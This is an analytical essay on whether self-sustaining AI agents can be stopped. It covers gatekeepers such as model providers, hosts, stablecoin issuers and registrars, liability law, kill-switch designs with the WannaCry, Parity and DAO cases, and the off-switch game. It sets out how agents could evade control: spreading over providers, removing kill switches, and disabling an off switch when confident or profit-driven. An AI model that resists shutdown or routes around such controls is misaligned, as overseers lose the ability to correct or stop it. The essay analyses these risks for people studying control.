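A company can also cut agents off by changing its prices. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using its flat-rate plans with outside agent software, starting with OpenClaw. Thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). A 50-fold increase would turn a $20 subscription into a $1,000 bill and bankrupt the agent in the worked budget within a month.

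Neither measure was aimed at self-sustaining agents. A company has to recognise an agent to remove it without cutting off other customers, and an agent that pays its bills and writes ordinary code may look much like any other customer.

The host has more complete control because it can delete a rented machine within minutes, though deciding to do so may take much longer. One hosting company banned the Delft students' server in less than a day, while another left their server running even though it had far exceeded its data limit. Trusted hardware can hide an agent's keys from the host, but it can't stop the host from shutting the machine down.

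If a host deletes the agent's machine, the agent can continue on another host, but it has to arrange this in advance because a stopped program cannot look for a new machine. It needs a second copy already running, or a backup and somebody to start it. If the only copy of its wallet keys was on the deleted machine, its money still exists but nobody can spend it.

Some agents buy all their services from one company. Conway Research's Conway Cloud, for example, supplies automatons with a server, access to language models and a domain name, so the company can take away all three at once.

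### Freezing a stablecoin

The company that issues a dollar-backed stablecoin holds the reserves behind the coins and controls the code that records who owns them. Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. According to Bitquery, which analyses blockchain data, Tether can use one command to freeze an address, which stops it from sending USDT, and another to delete a frozen address's balance. A single key authorises both commands, and the address's owner gets no warning. Bitquery counted 11,085 freezes between November 2017 and 12 August 2026.

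In April 2026, for example, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses, as Miller (2026) reported in *Tether Freezes $344 Million in USDT*. Most agents would be far smaller targets. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* gives a three-year total of $3.29 billion frozen at 7,268 addresses, an average of about $450,000 per address. That is more than 1,000 times the $430 that the agent in the worked budget saves for a copy. Tether could freeze such a small sum just as easily, but somebody would have to ask it to.

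Circle, which issues USDC, freezes much less. It blocked 372 addresses holding $109 million over the same period, and only under court or regulatory orders, according to SQ Magazine. An agent paid in USDC could therefore probably keep its money until a court or regulator ordered Circle to freeze it.

Range's *Onchain enforcement* found that stablecoin issuers often froze an address within 24 hours of the US government sanctioning it, and typically within a week. But they had frozen only 32 of the 88 sanctioned stablecoin addresses that Range examined. Delay gives owners time to move their money. Bitquery found that most of the money is still there if Tether acts within a week, but that it is gone after six months.

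A freeze doesn't stop the program, which can create a new wallet in seconds and ask customers to pay into it. But the agent loses its reserve, which the agent in the worked budget would need about 17 months to rebuild. If the next bill arrives before a customer pays, the agent goes bankrupt.

Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can freeze a bitcoin wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that nobody can block payments on such a network without controlling most of it, which is very hard. Bitcoin is therefore the obvious substitute, but its dollar price fluctuates and the agent's bills are in dollars. If bitcoin fell by a fifth, savings of $430 would shrink by $86, more than three months' surplus. This is one reason agents' payments mostly use stablecoins, so most of their money is in a form somebody can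 freeze.

### Exchanges, registrars and customers

An agent needs an exchange only if it has to pay somebody in ordinary money. The exchange can then close the agent's account or hold back a deposit once it recognises the funds. Marino and Juels note that regulation often targets the points where people exchange digital currency for ordinary money, and requires businesses there to identify their customers.

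These checks catch some money but miss a lot. In April 2022 Changpeng Zhao, then head of the exchange Binance, announced that it had recovered $5.8 million of the more than $600 million that North Korean hackers had stolen a month earlier from the network behind the game Axie Infinity. Binance had recovered about 1 percent of the total, from more than 86 accounts. An agent that loses its account might find an exchange with weaker checks, or suppliers that accept digital currency directly. Marino and Juels expect the growth of stablecoins to make exchanges less necessary.

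A domain registrar, which leases names such as example.com, could suspend an agent's name. The agent would keep running, but customers could no longer reach it through the old link. In August 2017 the registrar GoDaddy gave the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, 24 hours to move its name elsewhere. The site moved to Google, which cancelled the registration within hours, and it later reappeared under other names. An agent could also switch names, or sell through someone else's website, but it would have to win back its customers.

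Customers can cut an agent off by not buying from it, but this is usually slow because they rarely act together. A website that connects an agent with its customers can remove it immediately. Two publishing sites removed the agent samiopenlife this way. It could try other sites or sell to other agents, but these may have the same objections or less money.

Agents need customers, whatever their technical setup, unless they can live off a windfall, as Truth Terminal could. An agent can replace its model, host and currency and still fail because nobody wants what it sells.

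### Buterin's objection to Automaton

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, rejected the claim that Automaton was sovereign, because it depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When its founder, Sigil Wen, announced it in February 2026, Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong," according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. He argued that calling Automaton sovereign encouraged people to ignore the central points of control that Ethereum was meant to remove.

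EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that an agent's payment network may have no central owner, but its language model does, and giving the agent a wallet doesn't change that. Buterin was right about Automaton as it stood. The order against Fable 5 four months later supported his point, because a single letter from a government took a leading model away from everybody.

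Buterin's other objection would apply even to an agent that owned everything it used. He argued that lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. A person supervising an AI can notice and correct useless or harmful work, but errors have longer to accumulate if the AI runs unsupervised for months. Buterin thought that this mostly produces "slop" today, but that with a dangerously powerful AI it would maximise the risk of an irreversible outcome.

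If Automaton's developers answered the first objection by moving Automaton to a model that no company controlled, they would make the second worse, because one more group of people would lose the ability to intervene. Buterin can hold both views consistently only because he wanted a different kind of AI, one that gives people more power, and did not want Wen to build a more independent Automaton.

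An agent that must sell something to survive finds out every day whether people want it, and a defender of Automaton could point to this feedback. But the feedback reflects only what buyers think. Somebody who reads a fake review, or whose server the agent has broken into, isn't a customer and has no purchase to withhold.

Buterin doesn't object to agents having money. A week earlier, he had proposed that Ethereum let agents pay one another, post security deposits and settle disputes without a central intermediary, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). In 2013 he assumed that agents would need people's help, and he now wants to deliberately keep people involved.

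### Could an agent become unstoppable?

Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group based at several universities, take the possibility more seriously. Their review *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026, describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from its sandbox and copy itself.

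The review argues that the operator of an ordinary platform can suspend an agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised network has no operator with that authority, and its payments are final. Reputation doesn't help much either, because an agent gets a bad one only after doing harm and can start again under a new name. The review leaves open the research question of what could reliably detect and shut down an agent where no single party can intervene.

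It does suggest safeguards, such as spending caps and circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permission to pay when its spending suddenly changes. These could stop a faulty agent from emptying its wallet. They would do much less against an agent whose maker wanted it to be unstoppable, because the maker would choose a wallet without them.

The review also doesn't claim that such agents exist. It says copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", mainly because models struggle with identity checks. Palisade Research's agents had already copied themselves from machine to machine in May, but they broke into the machines instead of renting them, so they didn't have to pass identity checks.

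Qu and colleagues argue more directly against relying on outside control. They accept that cloud companies, platforms and governments can hinder an agent, but say it can spread itself over several providers and countries and pay from its own wallet. They conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why substitutes matter. Suppose an agent has six suppliers or gatekeepers, each with a 5 percent chance of cutting it off in any month, and that losing any one of them is fatal. The agent then has about a 2.5 percent chance of lasting a year. If it can replace a lost supplier or gatekeeper nine times in ten, its chance rises to about 70 percent.

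The calculation assumes that the cut-offs are independent, which overstates the agent's chance of surviving. If the agent commits a fraud that makes the news, its host, registrar and currency issuer may all act against it in the same week. Finding six substitutes at once, with its savings frozen, would be much harder than replacing one supplier at a time.

Qu and colleagues are probably right that outside control cannot guarantee that no such agent exists anywhere, just as the law hasn't eliminated spam. But the Skynet question depends largely on how common such agents become, because a population grows only if copies appear faster than people remove them. The agent that needs 17 months to save for a copy will leave fewer than 0.6 successors on average if it is cut off after ten months, so its line will die out.

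Qu and colleagues reply that rare things can still matter, as early malware and botnets did. That is a good reason to worry about what one persistent agent might do, such as running a fraud for years, but it doesn't make a runaway population more likely.

### What an open-weight model changes

An agent is harder to cut off if it doesn't need a particular company's model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a government has nobody to send a letter like the one Anthropic received. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that services already sell the use of such models for digital currency without requiring an account, and concludes that an agent can buy its own reasoning today. If one service shuts the agent out, the agent can use the same model through another.

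An agent that wants still more independence can run the model itself, on rented hardware or on a machine that a supporter owns.

| Who could cut it off | Rented private model | Open-weight model on rented hardware | Open-weight model on a supporter's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Stops it at once | No control | No control |
| Host | Stops it at once | Stops it at once, and suitable machines are harder to replace | The supporter can stop it |
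| Currency issuer | Can take its savings | Can take its savings | Can take its savings, but it has fewer bills |
| Exchange | Matters if suppliers want ordinary money | The same | Matters less |
| Registrar | Can hide it from customers | The same | The same |
| Customers | Can starve it | Can starve it sooner, if its costs are higher | Can starve it more slowly |

An open-weight model removes the agent's dependence on a model provider but leaves most of its other dependencies. It can increase the agent's dependence on its host, because the scaffold runs on almost any cheap server while a capable model needs a powerful processor. Fewer companies rent out these processors, so an agent that loses access to one may wait longer for a replacement.

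Independence also costs money. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a processor for five hours a day costs about $300 a month, twice what the agent in the worked budget pays for its rented model. Its total costs would rise to about $365 a month, so it would go bankrupt on revenue of $240 and keep less than a third of its former surplus on $430. A larger model would need several processors. Buying time on a shared service is cheaper because many customers split the cost, but the agent would depend on that service.

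Running on a supporter's own machine seems to solve the problem of the host, but the agent then depends on that supporter. A program can't legally own a computer, so the machine belongs to someone with a home address, an internet provider and an electricity bill. The owner can unplug it, and the police can visit him. A hundred willing supporters in different countries would be much harder to deal with, and their support would be closer to a political movement than a business.

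Whoever ran the machines could have switched off agents like those in Spore.fun, although *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes such agents as having "no human able to reach in and stop them".

### Who answers for an agent without an owner?

If people know who released an agent, there is at least somebody to take to court. Courts don't treat software as a legal actor, so they look to its developers and operators. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide, without deciding whether they were at fault. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

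People who give an agent away may face less liability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. But the directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who published an agent's code might owe nothing under it, while a company that sold a service built on the same code could owe a great deal.

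The harder case is an agent whose maker is unknown, dead or no longer in control. Marino and Juels imagine one that has to increase its holdings of digital currency and decides to start a pyramid scheme. The victims can see which address received their money, but they can't connect it to a person, and there may be nobody to prosecute and nothing to confiscate. Once several generations of copies have changed their own methods, even a known author could argue that he never designed the behaviour that did the harm.

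American financial rules have the same problem. Allen and colleagues explain that 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, regulates businesses that exchange or administer digital currency, but not people who only use it. Guidance from 2019 extended the rules to mixers, services that make payments harder to trace. This was the basis for prosecuting Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash, and the Netherlands brought a parallel case against Alexey Pertsev. The argument in these cases depends on running a service, not on having written the code. If an agent sets up, pays for and runs a service, prosecutors may have no good answer to the question of who the operator is.

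One proposal is to give agents a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that people could sue or fine, and that would have to carry insurance or post a bond. It would have duties but not human rights. They also warn that a developer could release a harmful agent, keep the profits and tell the victims to sue the program. An agent with $430 can't compensate many people. An agent whose maker ignores the law won't post a bond unless somebody refuses to do business with it without one.

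Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to attach duties to the agent's money, so that courts can freeze or seize it, and to hold people liable if they materially helped to release the agent or profited from it. American law already provides some of this for stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 and which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze or seize their coins and to obey lawful orders to do so. A court can use that power without knowing who released the agent, but it can't do the same with bitcoin unless somebody obtains the keys.

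Liability for helping an agent could extend to its host. Even a small risk might be enough to deter a host, since the one in the worked budget earns only $20 a month. If ignoring a complaint brought a 1 percent chance each month of a $5,000 fine, the expected monthly fine would be $50, and a sensible host would switch the machine off. This would also burden honest customers, because nervous hosts would demand more proof of identity from everyone. Qu and colleagues suggest related measures, such as watching for unusual patterns in how programs rent machines and checking for a human in sensitive places.

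They doubt that liability would deter people who release agents out of curiosity, conviction or malice. An agent can also move to a country with weaker rules. The European directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims left with nobody to sue, but it doesn't require them to.

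## Would a kill switch written into the code work?

An agent's maker can also build in a kill switch, a condition or command in the code that makes the agent stop for good. It can work very well on copies that still contain it, but anyone can delete it from open-source code. It therefore protects much better against accidents than against people who want an agent nobody can stop.

### Six designs

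The simplest kill switch shuts an agent down when it runs out of money. Conway Research's Automaton, for example, stops when its balance reaches zero. Nobody has to make a decision or send a message, and the rule applies to every copy that contains it. But an agent that made money through fraud would keep running, and anyone could keep a failing agent going by sending it a few dollars.

A maker can instead write an expiry date into the code. This works even if the maker has died or lost interest, but nobody can bring the date forward in an emergency. All the copies stop together if they inherit the same calendar date. If each copy instead gets 90 days from its own start, the copying may never end, because a copy can make a successor on day 89. Even with a shared date 90 days away, an agent whose copies doubled in number every week could grow from one copy to about 7,400 before the date arrived.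 The program also needs a trustworthy source for the date, since a dishonest host can set its computer's clock back.

Another design makes the copies depend on a regular signal, such as a message that the owner signs and publishes every day. If the owner dies or goes to prison, the messages stop and the copies shut down. But messages can also fail to arrive by accident. Suppose one in 100 does, and the failures are independent. A copy that stops after one missed message will last about 100 days on average. A copy that stops only after three missed messages in a row will last more than 2,700 years on average, but it will also run for about three days after its owner wants it to stop. Real failures come in clusters, so a careful owner would allow more than three missed messages. A thief who stole the signing key could keep the copies running against the owner's wishes.

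With a signed command, each copy regularly checks a website or blockchain for a stop order signed with the owner's secret key, and keeps running until it finds one. The order can stop every copy that reads it within minutes, but a copy that cannot reach the website or blockchain will keep running. If the owner loses the key, nobody can give the order. If somebody steals it, the thief can shut down every copy or demand money not to. The owner can reduce both risks by giving keys to three people and requiring any two to sign.

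If agents keep their money in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, the contract can include a kill switch that blocks all payments when a particular person or a majority of voters calls for it. The switch affects every copy that uses the contract, wherever it runs. But the copies keep running until a bill comes due, and a copy with a different wallet is unaffected. Requiring a vote protects the agents from one dishonest or mistaken owner, but voting takes time, and voters who share in the profits may want the agents to continue.

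Finally, the code can limit the number of copies. If each agent may make two copies and copying ends after five generations, one founder can have at most 62 descendants. This requires no central register and no decision by anyone. But the limit cannot shut down agents that already exist, and it fails if a bug resets the generation count.

### The web address that stopped WannaCry

The most famous kill switch, in the WannaCry worm, was probably not meant to be one. WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security company Sophos.

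Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, writes in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he ran the worm on a test machine and noticed it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to count the infected computers, as he had done with several thousand addresses used by other malware in the previous year.

Hutchins did not yet know that he had stopped the attack. An employee told him that registering the address had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files. He tested this by running the worm twice. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but it encrypted the test machine's files when he blocked the connection. The code for this was simple. The program quit if it got a response from the address, and otherwise it attacked.

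Hutchins thinks the worm's creators were trying to avoid researchers. Some sandboxes for studying malware answer requests to every web address, including unregistered ones. If an unregistered address answered, the worm was probably in a sandbox, and quitting would hide what it did. Mackenzie also thinks this explanation is more likely.

This kill switch had two obvious weaknesses. It needed no secret key, so anyone who paid to register the web address could trigger it. The worm also attacked unless it got an answer, so it still attacked computers that couldn't reach the address. Somebody soon tried to exploit the second weakness by flooding the address with traffic from a Mirai botnet. If the address had gone offline, the attack would have started again.

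### WannaCry without the switch

Hutchins warned immediately that somebody could remove the check and try again, and altered versions appeared within two days. The researcher Matt Suiche registered the new address that one of them used. He reported in *WannaCry*, under the name msuiche, that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading that version. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported another version with a different address, which the company had also registered.

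These versions still had a switch. But on 14 May somebody uploaded a version without a working switch to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. Researchers had not yet seen it spreading.

By the end of 2018 it was the most common version that Sophos detected. Over three months, the company's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers with 12,481 different files. The original WannaCry file appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the detections, and all bypassed the kill switch.

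The people who altered the files apparently didn't have the source code. They used a hex editor, which changes individual bytes in a finished program. About half of the files had a different web address or none. In others, the program ignored the result of the check, and one method needed only a two-byte instruction to jump over it.

This is strong evidence that selection can favour copies without a switch. The original version could no longer spread from a computer that reached the address, so nearly all the copies still spreading ignored it.

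The switch was still useful. Jamie Hankins, who had registered the address with Hutchins, said it prevented about 60 million attacks in June 2019. Those attacks would have come from copies of the original, which hardly appear in Mackenzie's figures because the switch kept them from spreading.

The outcome was also partly luck. All 2,725 files contained a damaged archive, so they could spread but couldn't encrypt anything. SearchSecurity reported that Hutchins blamed clumsy editing by amateurs. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that somebody could repair the damage and restart the attack. The broken versions gave some protection, because the original worm skipped computers that already had one. A worm that encrypts nothing also attracts less attention, which may have helped these versions last.

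### The stranger who froze 587 wallets

WannaCry's kill switch did not stop the altered copies. In November 2017, a different kind of switch affected everything that depended on it, but the wrong person triggered it.

Parity Technologies had written wallets for the Ethereum network that required several people to approve a payment. The wallets all relied on one shared smart contract, called a library, for their basic instructions. The library contained a function that allowed only its owner to destroy it. But Parity had never completed the setup, so the library had no owner.

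A user called devops199 ran the setup function, became the owner and then destroyed the library. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote on GitHub, in *anyone can kill your contract*. According to Parity's report, quoted by Sophos, the loss of the library blocked 513,774 ether (Ethereum's currency) in 587 wallets. The ether was worth well over $100 million at the time.

According to the law firm Proskauer, someone had recommended in early August that Parity complete the setup, which would have prevented the accident. Parity treated the recommendation as an improvement to include in a later update.

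Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher, told Fortune (2017) that only a "hard fork" could restore the library. A hard fork is a change to the network's rules that the people who run its computers have to adopt. They never agreed to one that would undo the destruction, so the money stayed frozen.

A designer of agents might well want a switch that affects every copy at once. But if 10,000 agents kept their savings behind a contract like Parity's, one stranger could bankrupt them all, including the harmless ones. A pause that the owner can reverse would be safer than permanent destruction, at least when somebody triggers the switch by mistake.

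### Stopping The DAO from outside

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as smart contracts on Ethereum. When an attacker began to empty it on 17 June 2016, its code gave nobody a way to stop the payments.

The attacker used a function that let investors split off their share of the money into a new fund, called a child DAO. By calling the function again before the first call had finished, the attacker could collect the same share many times in one transaction. The loss was 3.6 million ether, according to IEEE Spectrum. But the rules for new funds prevented anyone from withdrawing the money for about 27 days, as Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The delay gave people time to act, though it was not a kill switch.

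Buterin described a plan in which miners, the people whose computers processed Ethereum's transactions, would reject any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its children. Eleven days later, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the new software had a serious flaw. It let people make miners run code without paying the usual fee, so an attacker could slow the whole network.

The developers turned to a hard fork instead. On 20 July it moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, including money that friendly hackers had taken to keep it safe. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85 percent of miners had joined the fork. The other 15 percent stayed on the original chain, where the attacker kept what they had taken. That chain survives today as Ethereum Classic.

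People can sometimes stop code that has no kill switch, but in this case it took 33 days and the agreement of most of the network. They did this because a huge sum of money was at stake, and would be unlikely to do it for an agent with $430.

### Deleting the switch from open code

The people who altered WannaCry had to find the kill switch in a compiled program. With open-source code, anyone can find the switch by reading the source, delete a few lines and publish the result. A licence that forbade this would no longer be fully open, and somebody releasing a harmful agent anonymously would ignore it.

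Honest users may have reasons to delete the switch too. Someone who earns a living from an agent may worry that a developer they have never met could shut it down, and the Parity case suggests this worry is reasonable. The share of copies without a switch could therefore grow even if nobody intended any harm.

A small share is enough to undo the effect of the switch. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and 1 percent of them lack it. Triggering the switch leaves 100 copies. If these double every week, the time they need to recover is

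> weeks to recover = log₂(10,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.6

The population returns to 10,000 in under seven weeks. Triggering the switch again would then have no effect, because every copy descends from one that lacked it.

| Share of copies without the switch | Copies left | Weeks to return to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 13.3, if its line survives |

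Each tenfold reduction in the share adds only 3.3 weeks. The last row is different because a lineage that starts from a single copy can easily die out by chance.

Weekly doubling is realistic only for a program that takes over other people's machines. The agents in the worked budget pay for their copies and double every two months at best, so they would need about 13 months to grow back from 100 copies to 10,000. With the lower income of $240 a month, they would need more than nine years.

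### How selection works against the switch

Copies without the switch gain an enormous advantage when someone triggers it, but their share of the population can grow even before then. Suppose false alarms stop 5 percent of the copies with a switch every week, and both kinds otherwise multiply at the same rate. The share without a switch would rise from 1 percent to half in about 90 weeks. Triggering the switch then would remove only half of the population, and the remaining copies could replace that half in a week at the rate in the table.

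When an expiry date passes, it removes every copy that still has one, which has the same effect as triggering the switch. A limit on copies gives a steadier advantage to any line of agents that ignores it. A maker who wants most copies to keep the switch should therefore make false alarms rare and give users a good reason to trust whoever controls it.

The switch would still be useful. If a programming error makes an agent copy itself too often or flood a public service with requests, a signed command can stop it within minutes, before anyone has a reason to publish a version without the switch. Many people who run open-source software never change it, so their copies would keep the switch. The switch also gives an honest maker a way to obey a court order.

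A 99 percent reduction helps even when the population includes altered copies. It leaves defenders with 100 copies to find instead of 10,000, and several weeks to find them. If, in that time, they start removing copies faster than new ones appear, the population will shrink instead of recovering.

### Switches held outside the program

Someone who alters the agent can delete a kill switch in its code, but not the host's power switch. The host can also stop a program without ever having seen its code. But each host controls only its own machines, so stopping the agent everywhere requires finding every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made the same objection to AI kill switches in general in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

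A switch could also be built into the hardware. For example, a manufacturer could design processors that stop working unless they receive a new signed licence every month. Whoever issued the licences could then stop every program on a processor, whether or not its code had a switch. But this would not affect processors already in use, and a mistake or a stolen key could also shut down hospitals and businesses.

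Trusted hardware can combine the two approaches. The processor attests to a fingerprint of the code it is running, and deleting the switch changes that fingerprint. A host could agree to run only approved versions, or a smart contract could release money only to copies that prove they are approved. Someone who deleted the switch would then lose access to those hosts or that money.

This works only if the approved program cannot download and run new code afterwards, a restriction that would rule out much of what makes modern agents useful. Attackers have already produced false attestations on some processors. An agent could also avoid the check by finding hosts that don't require proof.

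### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly placed the duty to stop an AI on the company that develops or runs it. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers, before training the largest models, to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

Even if the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had become law, it would have done little about released copies. Its full shutdown requirement covered only training and the models and modified versions "controlled by a developer". A company that published a model's parameters would not have needed a way to stop a stranger's copy. The limit was sensible because no company could have met a stricter requirement without giving up open release, but it left out the copies that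 are hardest to stop.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using. This applied only if the customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models, defined as more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A single processor performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, so the requirement would not have applied to a host renting one to an ordinary agent.

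California later passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a kill switch. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most serious risks below agreed limits. A promise like this can prevent a release, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop a model that people have already downloaded.

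The attack on Hugging Face prompted the US Congress to consider stronger rules. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill from July 2026 that would require companies to keep the ability to limit, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, gained unauthorised access to its own parameters, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power.

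The proposed fines are up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. That seems too pessimistic for a model that runs on a company's own servers, since Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after a government order in June. Thierer also worries that companies would meet the minimum standard and do no more, which is harder to test in advance. Frazier objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who should trigger such a switch, what it should shut off and when.

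None of the federal proposals had become law by early October. ITPro also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling agents. One of its supporters, Congressman Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can verify who built the agents on American networks. Better identification would help hosts find unwanted copies, and a switch in the code cannot do that.

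The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to most open-source agents. It would cover only companies that offer a powerful model to outside users through their own service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would also exempt personal, academic and non-commercial use. The bill would place no duty on a hobbyist who published an agent without a switch or on someone who ran an open-weight model at home.

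An agent that rented its model from one of these companies could still stop if the government ordered a shutdown. But the bill could also require the company to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. That would protect ordinary customers from a sudden failure, but would also keep running any agent that the company hadn't recognised.

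## Would a capable agent let itself be switched off?

The WannaCry worm could not avoid its own kill switch until people edited the program. An agent built on a language model can read its own code and work out what a switch is for. If its instructions are to make money and stay in business, it can also work out that stopping would prevent both. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), contrasts such agents with an escalator, which stops when anybody presses its red button. A sufficiently capable AI system can strategically resist an interruption or find a way around it.

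This matters less if the model can't interfere with the switch. If the scaffold stops calling the model as soon as it finds a stop order, the model has no opportunity to resist. But many agents can run commands on the machine that holds their scaffold, and Conway Research's automatons can edit their own code. Some switches also depend on the model to comply, because the stop order is just another message in its input. Even a switch the agent can't tamper with needs a person to use it, and an agent that talks to its owner could persuade them not to.

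The maker of a capable agent therefore needs one that could get around its switch but has no reason to.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game between a robot and a person to look for a reason the robot would let itself be switched off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can take an action immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch.

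Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot trying to serve a person's interests never loses by waiting for that person to decide whether to switch it off, if the person always chooses correctly. The robot gains by waiting whenever it thinks its action could either help or harm, because the person will press the switch only if the action would do harm.

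Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then

> value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Waiting is better than stopping as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot does better to switch itself off, which is a harmless way to fail. The danger comes from a robot that is confident its action is good, because its best alternative to waiting is to act without permission.

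| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never strictly best |

A robot that is 99 percent confident has a reason to bypass anyone who chooses wrongly even one time in 30, and if it is completely certain, it has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a robot facing a fallible person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

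An agent can be right to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. They also found that designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be much less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. And if the robot can learn what people want from something other than their use of the switch, it may have a reason to disable the switch before learning that and deciding what to do.

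### An agent that only wants profit

The robot waits because it can learn about its own aim from the person's decision. An agent with the fixed aim of making money learns nothing about its aim from its owner. It may be very uncertain about next month's revenue, but the owner disliking its actions doesn't lower that revenue.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off for unrelated reasons to being struck by lightning. If the agent in the worked budget expects a $25 surplus next month and its owner has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it, its expected surplus is $22.50 if it leaves the switch alone and $25 if it disables the switch. If the agent expected a loss, it could stop by itself. It gains nothing in either case by letting the owner decide.

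The owner may know something about the business that the agent doesn't, for example that a stablecoin issuer is about to freeze the agent's wallet. An order to stop would then be useful information even to an agent that pursued only profit. But such an agent would have no reason to obey once it was confident that it understood its market better than the owner did.

A maker could instead build an agent whose aim is to make money only in ways its owner would approve of. The owner's orders would again be evidence about that aim, so the agent would again have a reason to wait. This works only while the owner is there to supply the evidence, and self-sustaining agents are meant to keep running after their owner dies or loses interest.

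### Learning to avoid the switch

An agent trained with reinforcement learning might also learn to avoid its off switch if it keeps losing reward when people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Roughly, a safely interruptible agent learns the behaviour it would have learned if nobody had ever interrupted it.

Suppose an action puts the agent in a position to earn a reward of 10, but an operator then interrupts it half the time, leaving it with nothing. Sarsa, a common learning method, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually did next. It would value this action at about 5, so the agent would learn to prefer an uninterrupted action worth 6. Q-learning, another method, uses the best next step available, whether or not the agent got to take it. It would still value the action at 10, so the interruptions would not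 affect what the agent learned.

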